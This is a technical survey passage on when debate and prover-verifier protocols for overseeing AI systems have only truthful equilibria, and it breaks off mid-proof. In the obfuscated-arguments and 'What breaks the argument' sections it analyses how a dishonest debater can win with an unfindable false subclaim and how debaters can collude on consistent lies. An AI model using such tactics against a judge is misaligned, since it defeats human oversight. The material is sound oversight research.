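In Ben-Porath and Lipman's model, each player i has a set Eᵢ(θ) of evidence it can present in state θ. A piece of evidence proves that the state is one in which the player could present it. The mechanism can reward or punish players for what they present, but it cannot force them to present anything.

Evidence can often prove that a claim is true but not that it is false. Someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece. Someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same noise. A judge who rules "can play" only after hearing a piece will still be right in both cases, provided that the person wants that verdict. A pianist who would rather be thought unable to play will make noise, and the judge will rule incorrectly.

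Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published an early analysis of partly verifiable reports in 1986. Each agent reports a type, but its true type limits which types it can report. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2011) classes this work as partial implementation and states its main condition, the nested range condition, for each agent separately. The condition requires that if type θ can pass for θ′, and θ′ can pass for θ″, then θ can also pass for θ″.

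Without such a condition, the revelation principle can fail. Suppose students can exaggerate their reading by one chapter but not by two, and a professor wants to pass those who have read at least two of three chapters. If she passes everyone who reports two or three, students who have read one chapter will report two and pass. If she passes only those who report three, students who have read one chapter fail, but she gets the right result only because students who have read two chapters falsely report three.

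Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied informed rivals who speak in sequence to a decision maker and can prove only some of their claims. They looked for rules of inference that lead the decision maker to the whole truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. When she knows that their preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough. She can believe a speaker's claim unless another speaker refutes it, because a false claim gives a rival a reason to refute it.

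Lipman and Seppi's results concern the equilibria of a fixed game, although Ben-Porath and Lipman say many of them translate directly into results about implementation. Ben-Porath and Lipman also point out that Lipman and Seppi assume all speakers have the same evidence and mostly let each speaker send only one message.

### Conditions for full implementation with evidence

Ben-Porath and Lipman study full implementation when all players know the state. Their condition, measurability, is simple:

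if Eᵢ(θ) = Eᵢ(θ′) for every player i, then f(θ) = f(θ′).

When preferences are the same in every state, this condition is necessary, because without a difference in evidence, the players again face the same game in both states. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that it is also sufficient, whatever the players' preferences, if the designer can use payments. No one makes or receives these payments in equilibrium. The designer needs to know little about the players' preferences, and the results still hold if players can forge evidence, as long as forging has some cost, however small.

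Kartik and Tercieux replace Maskin monotonicity with a weaker condition, evidence-monotonicity, which combines preferences and evidence. It takes the following form when a player either has a piece of evidence or cannot produce it. For each state θ, the designer chooses the evidence eᵢ*(θ) that each player i should present. Now take two states θ and θ′ with different right outcomes, and suppose that f(θ) falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′. At least one of these statements must be true:

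- for some player i, eᵢ*(θ) is not in Eᵢ(θ′);
- some player i has evidence in Eᵢ(θ′) that is not in Eᵢ(θ), and in state θ′ this player likes some other outcome better than f(θ).

Under this condition, if the players claim θ when the state is θ′, either they cannot produce the expected proof, or somebody can disprove the claim and gain by doing so. Kartik and Tercieux add evidence to Maskin's argument to prove that the condition is necessary for any number of players. If the players can produce the proof and nobody can gain by disproving the claim, an equilibrium that gives f(θ) in state θ is still an equilibrium in θ′.

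Maskin's canonical mechanism can also be adapted to use evidence. A consensus that the true state is θ counts only if everyone presents the evidence expected in θ. If a single dissenter presents evidence that cannot exist in θ, the designer grants whatever outcome the dissenter requests. This is safe because no one can present such evidence when the consensus is true.

The results that guarantee full implementation differ in what else they need:

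| Result | Condition on the rule | Players | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Lipman | measurability | two or more | payments that may be large, players who move in turn and reason backwards from the end, and a boundedness assumption |
| Ben-Porath and Lipman | measurability | three or more | arbitrarily small payments and an integer game |
| Kartik and Tercieux | evidence-monotonicity | three or more | no veto power |

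The requirement that somebody gain from the disproof matters in a debate. Suppose ruling for debater A is right in state θ but wrong in state θ′, and the debaters care only about the verdict. If the true state is θ′ but both debaters argue as if it were θ, A gets the verdict it wants. If only A has the evidence that disproves θ, the judge won't see it, because A has no reason to present it. Either B must be able to disprove θ, or the proof expected in θ must be unavailable in θ′. Alternatively, the designer can use payments to reward A for presenting evidence against its own side.

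Measurability compares states in pairs, which may not be enough if players lack the time to present everything. Suppose one expert knows which of two statements, a and b, are true, but can prove at most one of them. Nobody else has any evidence, and nobody's preferences depend on the state. The expert's available evidence differs between any two states. But any proof the expert presents when both statements are true would also be available if only the proven statement were true. The outcome when both are true must therefore equal the outcome when only a is true or the outcome when only b is true.

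Kartik and Tercieux give this example with three or more experts who can each prove one statement. That version fails because the designer could ask one expert to prove a and another to prove b, and both proofs exist only when both statements are true. Their general point stands when one player holds all the evidence. With three or more players and no veto power, measurability is enough if every player can present all its evidence at once and the designer can always offer each player something better.

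### Glazer and Rubinstein's limited judge

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a judge, called the listener, who has time for only two arguments. A question has five aspects, each favouring either debater 1 or debater 2, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible states. The right verdict is for the debater favoured by at least three aspects. Only the debaters know the state. A debater can argue only by showing that an aspect favours their own side, and cannot lie about it.

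If debater 1 could raise three arguments, the listener would never make a mistake. With a limit of two, mistakes are unavoidable under these rules, so Glazer and Rubinstein look for the format that leads to mistakes in the fewest states. A state in which the wrong debater wins half the time counts as half a mistake.

With one speaker, the best rule is that debater 1 wins only if he shows that two aspects from {1, 2, 3} or both aspects from {4, 5} favour him. If at least three aspects favour him, two of them must be in the same group, so he always wins when he should. He wins wrongly only when exactly two aspects favour him and both are in the same group, which happens in four states. If any two aspects were enough, he would win wrongly in all ten states where exactly two favour him.

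If the debaters speak simultaneously, with one argument each, the minimum is five. If they speak in turn, it falls to three, which the listener can achieve with the following rule:

| Debater 1 shows aspect | Debater 2 wins by showing aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 4 and 5 favour debater 1. If he shows aspect 5, debater 2 can answer only with 1 or 4. Both favour debater 1, so debater 2 has no answer and debater 1 rightly wins. If only aspects 1 and 5 favour debater 1, debater 2 can answer 1 with 2 and 5 with 4, so debater 1 rightly loses. The listener makes a mistake only when the aspects that favour debater 1 are exactly {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {1, 3, 5}.

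Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, although all aspects carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has such a pair. They suggest that this may explain how students in Tel Aviv chose counterarguments. In a debate about which of two television channels was better, one side cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. Asked to reply with either Wednesday's or Thursday's report, about 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday's. Listeners may take a reply that skips Wednesday as an admission that Wednesday's programmes favour the other side.

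Once the listener has committed to a rule, the debaters play a zero-sum game in each state. All equilibria of that game give the same chance of a mistake, so partial and full implementation coincide. This changes if the listener can't commit and instead chooses the likelier verdict after hearing the arguments. The rule with three mistakes is still part of an equilibrium, but Glazer and Rubinstein describe another, which they find particularly natural. In it, each debater raises the first available argument in numerical order, with debater 2 starting from the aspect after the one debater 1 raised, and the listener infers accordingly. This equilibrium produces mistakes in seven states.

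Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate with no mistakes. Debater 1 lists three aspects he claims favour him, without proving any of them. Debater 2 wins if and only if she can show that one of the three favours her. If debater 1 has three good aspects, he lists them and wins. If he has two or fewer, every list contains a false claim, and debater 2 refutes it. This fully implements the right verdict with two players and no payments, and the listener checks at most one aspect.

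They set this format aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but it is closer to proposals for AI debate, in which the judge checks only the step in dispute. It also works for any odd number of aspects if debater 1 lists a bare majority of them, and the listener still checks only one aspect. Most of the improvement over the earlier formats comes from letting debater 1 make claims that the listener doesn't check unless debater 2 objects.

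### Designing the rule for choosing a winner

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) allow any finite number of states and arguments. The judge knows how likely each state is and which arguments each debater would have in it. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule M(i, a₁, a₂), the probability that debater i wins if the debaters present arguments a₁ and a₂. The debaters then choose their arguments simultaneously. In the version Heckett and Conitzer analyse most closely, the error of a rule is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

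The main example has two economists who disagree about the minimum wage. One has 32 historical cases supporting their side and the other has only 8. A politician wants to know which side has more, and he has time to check four cases from each. Both can supply four, so he learns nothing just from receiving them. But the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can choose among only 70.

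The politician can exploit this difference by randomly marking sets of four before the debate, with probability about 0.0045 for each economist and set. A marked set beats an unmarked one. For each pair of marked sets, he decides in advance, at random, which economist wins. On average, the economist with more cases has about 162 marked sets and the other has about 0.3. If the economist with fewer cases does have a marked set, the other can almost certainly find one that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the wrong economist with probability at most 0.000035.

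The economist with more cases needs to know which sets the opponent could present. If the debaters don't know this about each other, the politician can rank all the sets at random for each economist and rule for whoever presents the higher-ranked one. Each economist then presents their highest-ranked set. By the reference's own calculation, the wrong side wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a similar difference holds in general. Let r be the number of arguments available to the right side divided by the number available to the wrong side. When the debaters know each other's arguments, the smallest achievable error falls faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in r. When they don't, in some debates no rule can bring the error below 1/(2r).

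These guarantees cover every equilibrium when the debaters know each other's arguments, because each state again gives a zero-sum game. With private information the game is still zero-sum, so debater 1's overall chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. But debater 1 can win in different states in different equilibria, so the judge can be wrong more often in some equilibria than in others. Heckett and Conitzer avoid this problem by assuming that each debater knows whether it should win. The debate then splits into two separate zero-sum games, one for each debater who could be the right winner. In each game, the wrong debater's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium.

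All these rules reward the side with more arguments that pass the check, so they lead to the truth only if the true answer has more of them. If selective quotation gave a false answer 32 supporting examples and the true answer only 8, the politician's rule would favour the false answer just as reliably.

Finding a perfect rule is also computationally hard. Given a full description of a debate and a rule, a computer can calculate the rule's error in time polynomial in the size of the input. But deciding whether a zero-error rule exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even the full description may be too large to use. With 200 historical periods to choose from, the politician's rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

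### What the judge has to be able to check

Measurability applies to every format of debate between systems whose preferences do not depend on the state. It requires that, for every pair of states with different right answers, some check that a player can ask for comes out differently. In the code example, suppose the program is unsafe because a certain input makes it leak data. A debater who knows that input can give it to the judge, who runs the program and sees the leak. Safe code has no such input, so the judge can rule "safe" unless a debater produces one. But if neither debater can find the input, every check they can offer comes out as it would for safe code, so no format or rewards can make the verdict correct in both cases.

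Real checks make errors, but most of the models above treat evidence as conclusive. Kartik and Tercieux's general model allows evidence that a player can produce in any state, though more easily in some states than in others, and an unreliable judge can have a similar effect on incentives. If a claim passes the check 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, sending the same message yields a different expected reward in each state, and the equilibria can differ too. If every claim passes equally often whether it is true or false, the expected rewards are the same in every state and the original impossibility result applies again.

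## Do the debate theorems promise one good equilibrium or only good equilibria?

Published debate theorems usually state what an honest debater can achieve against any opponent, and rarely describe the whole set of equilibria. But when the two debaters want opposite verdicts, such a guarantee restricts every equilibrium, because a debater who gets less than honesty guarantees has a reason to switch to honesty.

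### From a guarantee to every equilibrium

The following derivation is the reference's own. Debater A defends a claim and debater B attacks it. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts the claim, so A's payoff is v and B's is 1 − v. Suppose the protocol has completeness c and soundness s in this sense:

- If the claim is true, A has an honest strategy that makes v at least c, whatever B does.
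- If the claim is false, B has an honest strategy that keeps v at or below s, whatever A does.

In any approximate equilibrium, neither debater can gain more than e by changing its strategy alone. If the claim is true, A could get at least c by switching to its honest strategy, so it already gets at least c − e. If the claim is false, B could push v down to s, so v is at most s + e.

These two ranges do not overlap when 2e < c − s. The designer can then repeat the debate between the same two systems and accept the claim if the judge accepts it in more than a fraction (c + s)/2 of the runs. With enough runs, every approximate equilibrium gives the right verdict with high probability, which is full implementation up to a small chance of error. The argument covers mixed strategies and equilibria in which neither debater plays honestly.

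Training covers many questions at once, so a debater with little to gain on average may still have a lot to gain on a few questions. On each question with the wrong verdict, the debater on the side of the truth could gain at least (c − s)/2 by switching to honesty. So if neither debater can gain more than e on average, the verdict is wrong on at most a fraction 4e/(c − s) of the questions.

By the same reasoning, if a liar has a strategy that beats every opponent, every equilibrium gives the wrong verdict. The equilibria of a zero-sum debate are therefore either all good or all bad.

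### The original debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which the two systems may also give the same answer. The human judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information.

Irving and colleagues hope that in all Nash equilibria, both systems will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. That would be full implementation of honest behaviour as well as of the right answer. They don't prove it, and their hope depends on a claim they regard as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

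Their theorem concerns a simplified game in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. A argues for "yes" and B for "no". They take turns making statements, and then H gives its verdict. The theorem applies to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. For each such problem, there is a judge H for which A can force a win exactly when the right answer is "yes". Forcing a win means that A has an opening statement such that, whatever B replies, A has a further statement, and so on until H accepts.

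In one example, A gives a count of the primes below a huge number x and a count of those below x/2. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and B says which. A then splits that half in two. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

Since one side can always force a win, c = 1 and s = 0, and every approximate equilibrium with e below 1/2 gives the right verdict. The theorem therefore yields full implementation, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes this assumption. In the prime-counting debate, for example, B has to know the correct count for each half.

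Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only the pixels the debaters revealed. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar revealed three pixels each, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The researchers assigned the roles and used a search algorithm to find strong moves for both players, so the result estimates how often the truth can win. If the search found optimal play, every equilibrium of the game with these roles gives the wrong verdict on the other 11% of images.

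### Debates that an honest system can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, A writes out a whole computation step by step, including any steps that call for human judgement. B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier results it uses. An honest A passes the check whichever step B names. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by running the computation itself.

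The definition of a successful protocol fixes one honest strategy for each side in advance. Honest A must win on true claims against every B, and honest B must win on false claims against every A. The opponents may have unlimited computing time, while the honest strategies need time roughly proportional to T log T for a computation of T steps. The definition does not mention equilibria, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate it in an appendix as a guarantee for each side of a zero-sum game, and use this to justify training debaters against each other.

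In this protocol c = 1 and s = 0. The version described earlier, in which B can stop A at any step to object, is for human judgements that vary from person to person. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for instance, A might say that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If B objects, the verdict depends on whether about 3/4 of human raters find one.

This version also needs a fair source of randomness, because A could otherwise pick an unlikely result at every step and reach a misleading conclusion. A and B each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the result. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too.

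The theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so equilibria give the right verdict for any e below 0.1. By the reference's calculation, taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise the honest side's chance of winning from 60% to 99%.

The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the computation. K measures how far the final answer can shift when human judgements shift slightly. With the published constants, the disputed step would require about 20 million samples of human judgement even if K = 1, by the reference's own calculation.

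Under its assumptions, doubly-efficient debate fully implements the verdict a person would reach by reading the whole transcript and judging every step. If people systematically misjudge some steps, the guarantee favours the wrong answer. The protocol also requires both debaters to predict human judgement accurately and debater A to write out the entire argument. For problems where A must first find a solution, such as a plan for a study, the theorem assumes A has already found it.

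### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out everything gives up a main advantage of the original proposal, in which a debate follows one short path through an argument far too long to write down. But these short debates have a weakness that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so that both debaters know one of them is false, but neither can find out which.

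*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A nevertheless claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. B has to choose the interval where A is lying. If B guesses at random at each stage, its chance of ending on a factor is about 2/x, which is negligible for a number hundreds of digits long.

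In the zero-sum argument's terms, the best soundness that a feasible B can achieve is close to 1 instead of 0. The honest strategy that the 2018 theorem relies on still exists, but no trainable system can carry it out. When only feasible strategies are available, A can claim that x is prime and win almost every time, so the judge accepts the lie in every equilibrium.

### Prover-estimator debate

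Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by relieving B of the duty to find the false subclaim. A, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and supports the answer with subclaims. B, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows, over d levels of subclaims:

1. B states the probability that the right answer is "yes". The protocol draws a random answer with that probability, and A receives a small reward if the draw matches its own answer.
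2. A says whether B's probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the question into q subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining their truth values.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws truth values from them and combines the draws by the rule. If A called B's earlier probability too low, A earns the combined result (1 or 0) minus that probability. If A called it too high, A earns the reverse.
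4. A picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the probability B gave it.
5. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

B loses whatever A earns. In the prime-number example, B can say that exactly one of the q intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, and A has no better information. In the simplest case, A picks an interval and claims that B has underestimated the probability that it is free of factors. A gains 1/q if the interval is free of factors and loses 1 − 1/q if it contains the factor, so A's expected gain is zero.

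The protocol works only for arguments that are robust to small errors. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is assigned the wrong truth value with probability at most δ, the combined conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. Suppose a claim depends on whether most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires errors about a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. If the claim is true only when all q subclaims are true, as in a mathematical proof, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = q.

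Rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first reward is at most 1/256, and the later ones have scales of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and A says so, but B gives "yes" a probability of zero to deny A the first reward. If B then gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, A earns 1/64. If B lies again to stay consistent, stability forces B's error on some subclaim to be at least 1/4, and A can pursue that subclaim at a scale of 1/16, which again earns A at least 1/64. However long B delays, A expects at least 1/64, so B does better by conceding the first reward.

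Under the guarantee, a single honest prover does well against every estimator, provided that a stable decomposition exists and the prover can answer every subclaim. For every prover, there is also an estimator that limits the reward that prover can get from wrong answers, but this estimator may depend on the prover in a complicated way. The natural equilibrium concept is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds.

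Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads A to answer almost all questions correctly. This is full implementation, relaxed to allow a few wrong answers. Their Theorem 6.2 shows that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover, A's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε if the approximation error is below ε/ρ^(d+1).

The proof resembles the zero-sum argument. Suppose A answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly, with everything measured in units of the reward at stake, 1/ρ^(d+1). An estimator can limit A's payoff to about 1 − γ + ε, and the estimator's actual response is within ε of the best one. An honest prover would earn at least 1 − 2ε. A would gain less than ε by switching to honesty, so γ must be below 5ε.

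The margins are narrow. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the reward at stake is 1/256, or about 0.004, and the approximation error must be below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008. The theorem also assumes that, on all but about one question in 12,800, the decomposition is stable and A can answer its subclaims. Under these conditions, it guarantees that more than 90% of A's answers are correct.

The same inequalities hold in an approximate Nash equilibrium if A plays a pure strategy, because the theorem gives an estimator for that strategy. This is this report's own deduction. It does not extend to a prover that randomizes, because the theorem does not give a single estimator that works against a mixture of provers.

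When no stable decomposition exists, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer, but A still cannot earn the full reward with a wrong answer. If the estimator responds well, the developer can therefore recognise the failure from A's low average reward.

The definition of stability has changed since the 2025 preprint, whose main theorem contained an error. The preprint used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), while the July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and joined as authors.

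### Debate with a limit on sensitivity

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). B no longer has to give probabilities. A states an answer, splits the question into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If these truth values don't imply A's answer, A loses at once. B then checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, A loses. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a single claim that a human judges.

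The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. B gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn A's conclusion has total weight at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and A loses if it exceeds ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that having sensitivity at most ρ is equivalent to ρ-stability.

Suppose A says 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. Overturning the conclusion takes 17 reversals, so B can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If A says 50 papers support the claim, a single reversal is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of ρ = 4, A may make the first argument but not the second.

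B can also use the weights to sample subclaims, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If A's conclusion is false, correcting the subclaims A misjudged would overturn it, so those subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, while all the subclaims together have at most ρ. B therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that A misjudged. Over d levels, a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, even if B doesn't know where the error is. In the prime-number example, a single interval containing a factor makes A's claim false, so the sensitivity equals the number of intervals, and B can reject the argument based on its form alone.

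With ρ = 4 and d = 3, B has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each run. By the reference's own calculation, 293 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements.

The guarantee holds for each question separately, and B's honest strategy does not depend on what A does, so the zero-sum argument covers all approximate Nash equilibria, including mixed ones. The bound takes a slightly different form here because A chooses its own answer. An honest A always wins, so A's chance of winning in equilibrium is at least 1 − e. If A answers wrongly with probability γ, an honest B would reduce A's chance of winning to at most 1 − γ/64, so in equilibrium that chance is at most 1 − γ/64 + e. Combining the two bounds shows that γ is at most 128e.

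To get 90% of answers right with single runs, e must be at most about 0.0008, ten times the error that prover-estimator debate allows in the calculation above. If there are 293 runs and A loses the whole debate by losing any one of them, e can be as large as 0.049.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that honestly following the protocol is a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for A under the theorem's assumptions, because an honest A with a stable decomposition wins against every B, and no strategy can do better.

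The claim is too strong for B under the usual definition. The guarantee applies to whichever side defends the truth. When A is honest, B loses whatever it does, so honesty is no better for B than any other strategy. When A makes mistakes, B can sometimes do better by departing from the prescribed sampling.

Suppose A's claim about the 99 papers is true, but one of the 66 papers it lists as supportive is not. B needs 16 runs to catch a false majority with 99% probability, and in those runs the prescribed sampling has about a 22% chance of finding the one bad paper. A debater that already knows which paper is bad can pick it immediately and win, even though A's overall answer is right. These figures are this report's own calculations.

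The argument about equilibria relies only on the two guarantees for the side that defends the truth, so it does not require dominance. It does not address whether the losing side has any reason to be honest. The comparison with prover-estimator debate still favours the newer protocol, because B no longer needs a response tailored to A.

### How much any such protocol must cost

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about human judgement. They treat B and the judge as a single honest checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to A freely. Human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn it only by asking about one claim at the bottom of the tree at a time.

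Suppose every step in the tree has sensitivity of at least ρ, and no claim at the bottom appears twice. Then for any checker that looks up at most m judgements, there is an alternative set of human judgements that reverses the right answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. The proof finds a set of claims that the checker rarely looks at but that would overturn the conclusion if reversed.

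A checker that is right with probability at least 99% in both cases therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d lookups. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 63, compared with the 293 runs calculated above. If every subclaim matters, ρ equals q, and the bound is close to the number of lookups needed to check the whole tree.

This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may need only one human judgement, because the lower bound also counts B's predictions of what a human would say. In that protocol, B has to go through the entire computation to find the error.

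To escape the bound, a protocol would need to use some structure in human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an example of a protocol with a single prover and no opponent that works if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Li and colleagues doubt that similar methods could work for human judges, because the methods would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgement.

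### What breaks the argument

The step from guarantees to equilibria relies on the debaters wanting opposite verdicts. A designer might change this by rewarding agreement, as in the earlier example with two answerers. Suppose that in the transcript debate B may decline to object, and both debaters then receive a bonus of g. If A presents a false transcript, B gets 1 for pointing out the error and g for staying silent, so silence about the lie is an equilibrium when g is at least 1. Irving and colleagues considered a similar scheme in 2018, rewarding both systems when both seem honest, and warned that the systems could then collude on lies that sound consistent.

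Shared interests can weaken the guarantee even without a bonus. Suppose each debater's payoff also includes the other's reward, weighted by κ between 0 and 1, perhaps because both are copies of one model. Switching to honesty then gains a debater only 1 − κ times as much as before, and the condition for the right verdict becomes 2e < (1 − κ)(c − s). With c = 3/5, s = 2/5 and κ = 0.9, e must be below 0.01 instead of 0.1. At κ = 1, the debaters' payoffs do not depend on who wins, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

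The argument also fails if training cannot produce the honest strategy, as with obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the estimator may need much more computation than the prover. For five subclaims per level and the values used above, the upper bound on the estimator's size is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors, and each unit of that size may include a call to the prover. A much smaller estimator may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover an estimator only as large as the prover.

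The table assumes that the debaters care only about their rewards and that human judgement is right on the claims it settles.

| Protocol | Guarantee | Equilibria covered | Verdict | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a human judge, Irving and colleagues | none proved | all Nash equilibria, as a hope | open | lying is harder than refuting a lie |
| Debate with an algorithm as judge, Irving and colleagues | the side of the truth beats every opponent | approximate Nash, e below 1/2 | full, for the right answer | unlimited computing power |
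| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | one fixed honest strategy per side works against every opponent | approximate Nash, e below 1/2, or below 0.1 if judgements vary | full, for the answer that a complete human check would give | a written argument that people could check in full; debaters that predict human judgement |
| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | one honest prover works against every estimator; each prover has an estimator that limits it | approximate Stackelberg, led by the prover | full, for almost all questions | a stable decomposition; a prover that can answer the subclaims; a large enough estimator |
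| Debate with a limit on sensitivity, Li and colleagues | the side of the truth has a fixed strategy that works against every opponent | approximate Nash, with at most 2eρ^d of answers wrong in single runs | full, for each question, as e approaches 0 | a stable decomposition; a prover that can answer the subclaims |

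## Do prover–verifier games have only good equilibria?

Debate is zero-sum, so its equilibria are either all good or all bad. In a prover–verifier game, both players want the verifier to accept true claims, and they disagree only about false ones. Because their interests partly overlap, the same game can have both good and bad equilibria.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for neural networks and studied which versions have only good equilibria. This is the question of full implementation under another name. In the paper's model, the players face a yes-or-no question, called the instance. The prover sends one message, and the verifier, a less capable network, states a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is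 −ln of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", so the prover wants that probability to be high whatever the correct answer is.

A good protocol, in their sense, is complete and sound without error.

### Eight orders of play

A strategy in this game is a setting of a network's weights. The players can choose their weights at the same time or one after the other, and they can learn the instance before, between or after these choices, which gives eight games. For each game, Anil and colleagues ask whether being at an equilibrium is necessary for having a good protocol, and whether it is sufficient. If it is necessary, every good protocol is an equilibrium, which gives partial implementation as long as a good protocol exists. If it is sufficient, every equilibrium is a good protocol, which gives full implementation.

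| Order of play | Necessary | Sufficient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
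| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, they can fail to coordinate and end up in a bad equilibrium. Suppose half of the claims are true, the verifier cannot judge them unaided, and the prover always sends the same message. The verifier ignores the message and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693, compared with 0 under a good protocol. The verifier cannot improve alone because the messages contain no information, and the prover cannot improve alone because the verifier ignores whatever it sends. Simultaneous play therefore gives partial but not full implementation.

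The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its weights after seeing the instance. If the answer is "yes", the rule "always say yes" has zero loss, and if the answer is "no", so does "always say no". The verdict is right only because the verifier used the correct label to choose its weights, and an overseer does not have that label for the questions that matter. Neither rule checks anything, and "always say yes" would accept any false claim.

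Anil and colleagues also mark the good protocol as not an equilibrium in these four games. This seems too strict under their own definitions. A verifier that uses the good rule has zero loss on every instance, and the prover cannot do better against it, so the good protocol is still an equilibrium. But it is one of many, and nothing favours it over the trivial rules.

When the prover commits first, the failure is called flood-the-zone, after a disinformation strategy. The prover chooses how informative to make its messages, and the verifier interprets them as accurately as it can. Suppose half of the messages leave the verifier 75% confident of "yes" and the other half leave it 25% confident. The prover's average loss is −½ ln 0.75 − ½ ln 0.25 ≈ 0.84, which is worse than the 0.693 it gets by revealing nothing. The verifier's average confidence is one half in both cases, but because the loss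 is logarithmic, a drop in confidence raises the prover's loss more than an equal rise lowers it. If the messages fully reveal the truth, the prover's loss is infinite, because the verifier gives "yes" zero probability whenever the claim is false.

These calculations, which are the reference's own, also show that the verifier prefers the good equilibrium to the uninformative one, while the prover prefers the reverse. A designer therefore can't count on the two players to reach the good equilibrium out of shared interest.

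### How commitment by the verifier removes the bad equilibrium

The bad equilibrium disappears if the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the instance and the prover then responds to that rule. The proof compares any other commitment with a perfect rule v*, which Anil and colleagues assume is available to the verifier.

1. If the verifier commits to v*, a prover with a true claim can get it accepted only by sending a valid proof, so it sends one. With a false claim, no message works. The verifier's loss is 0.
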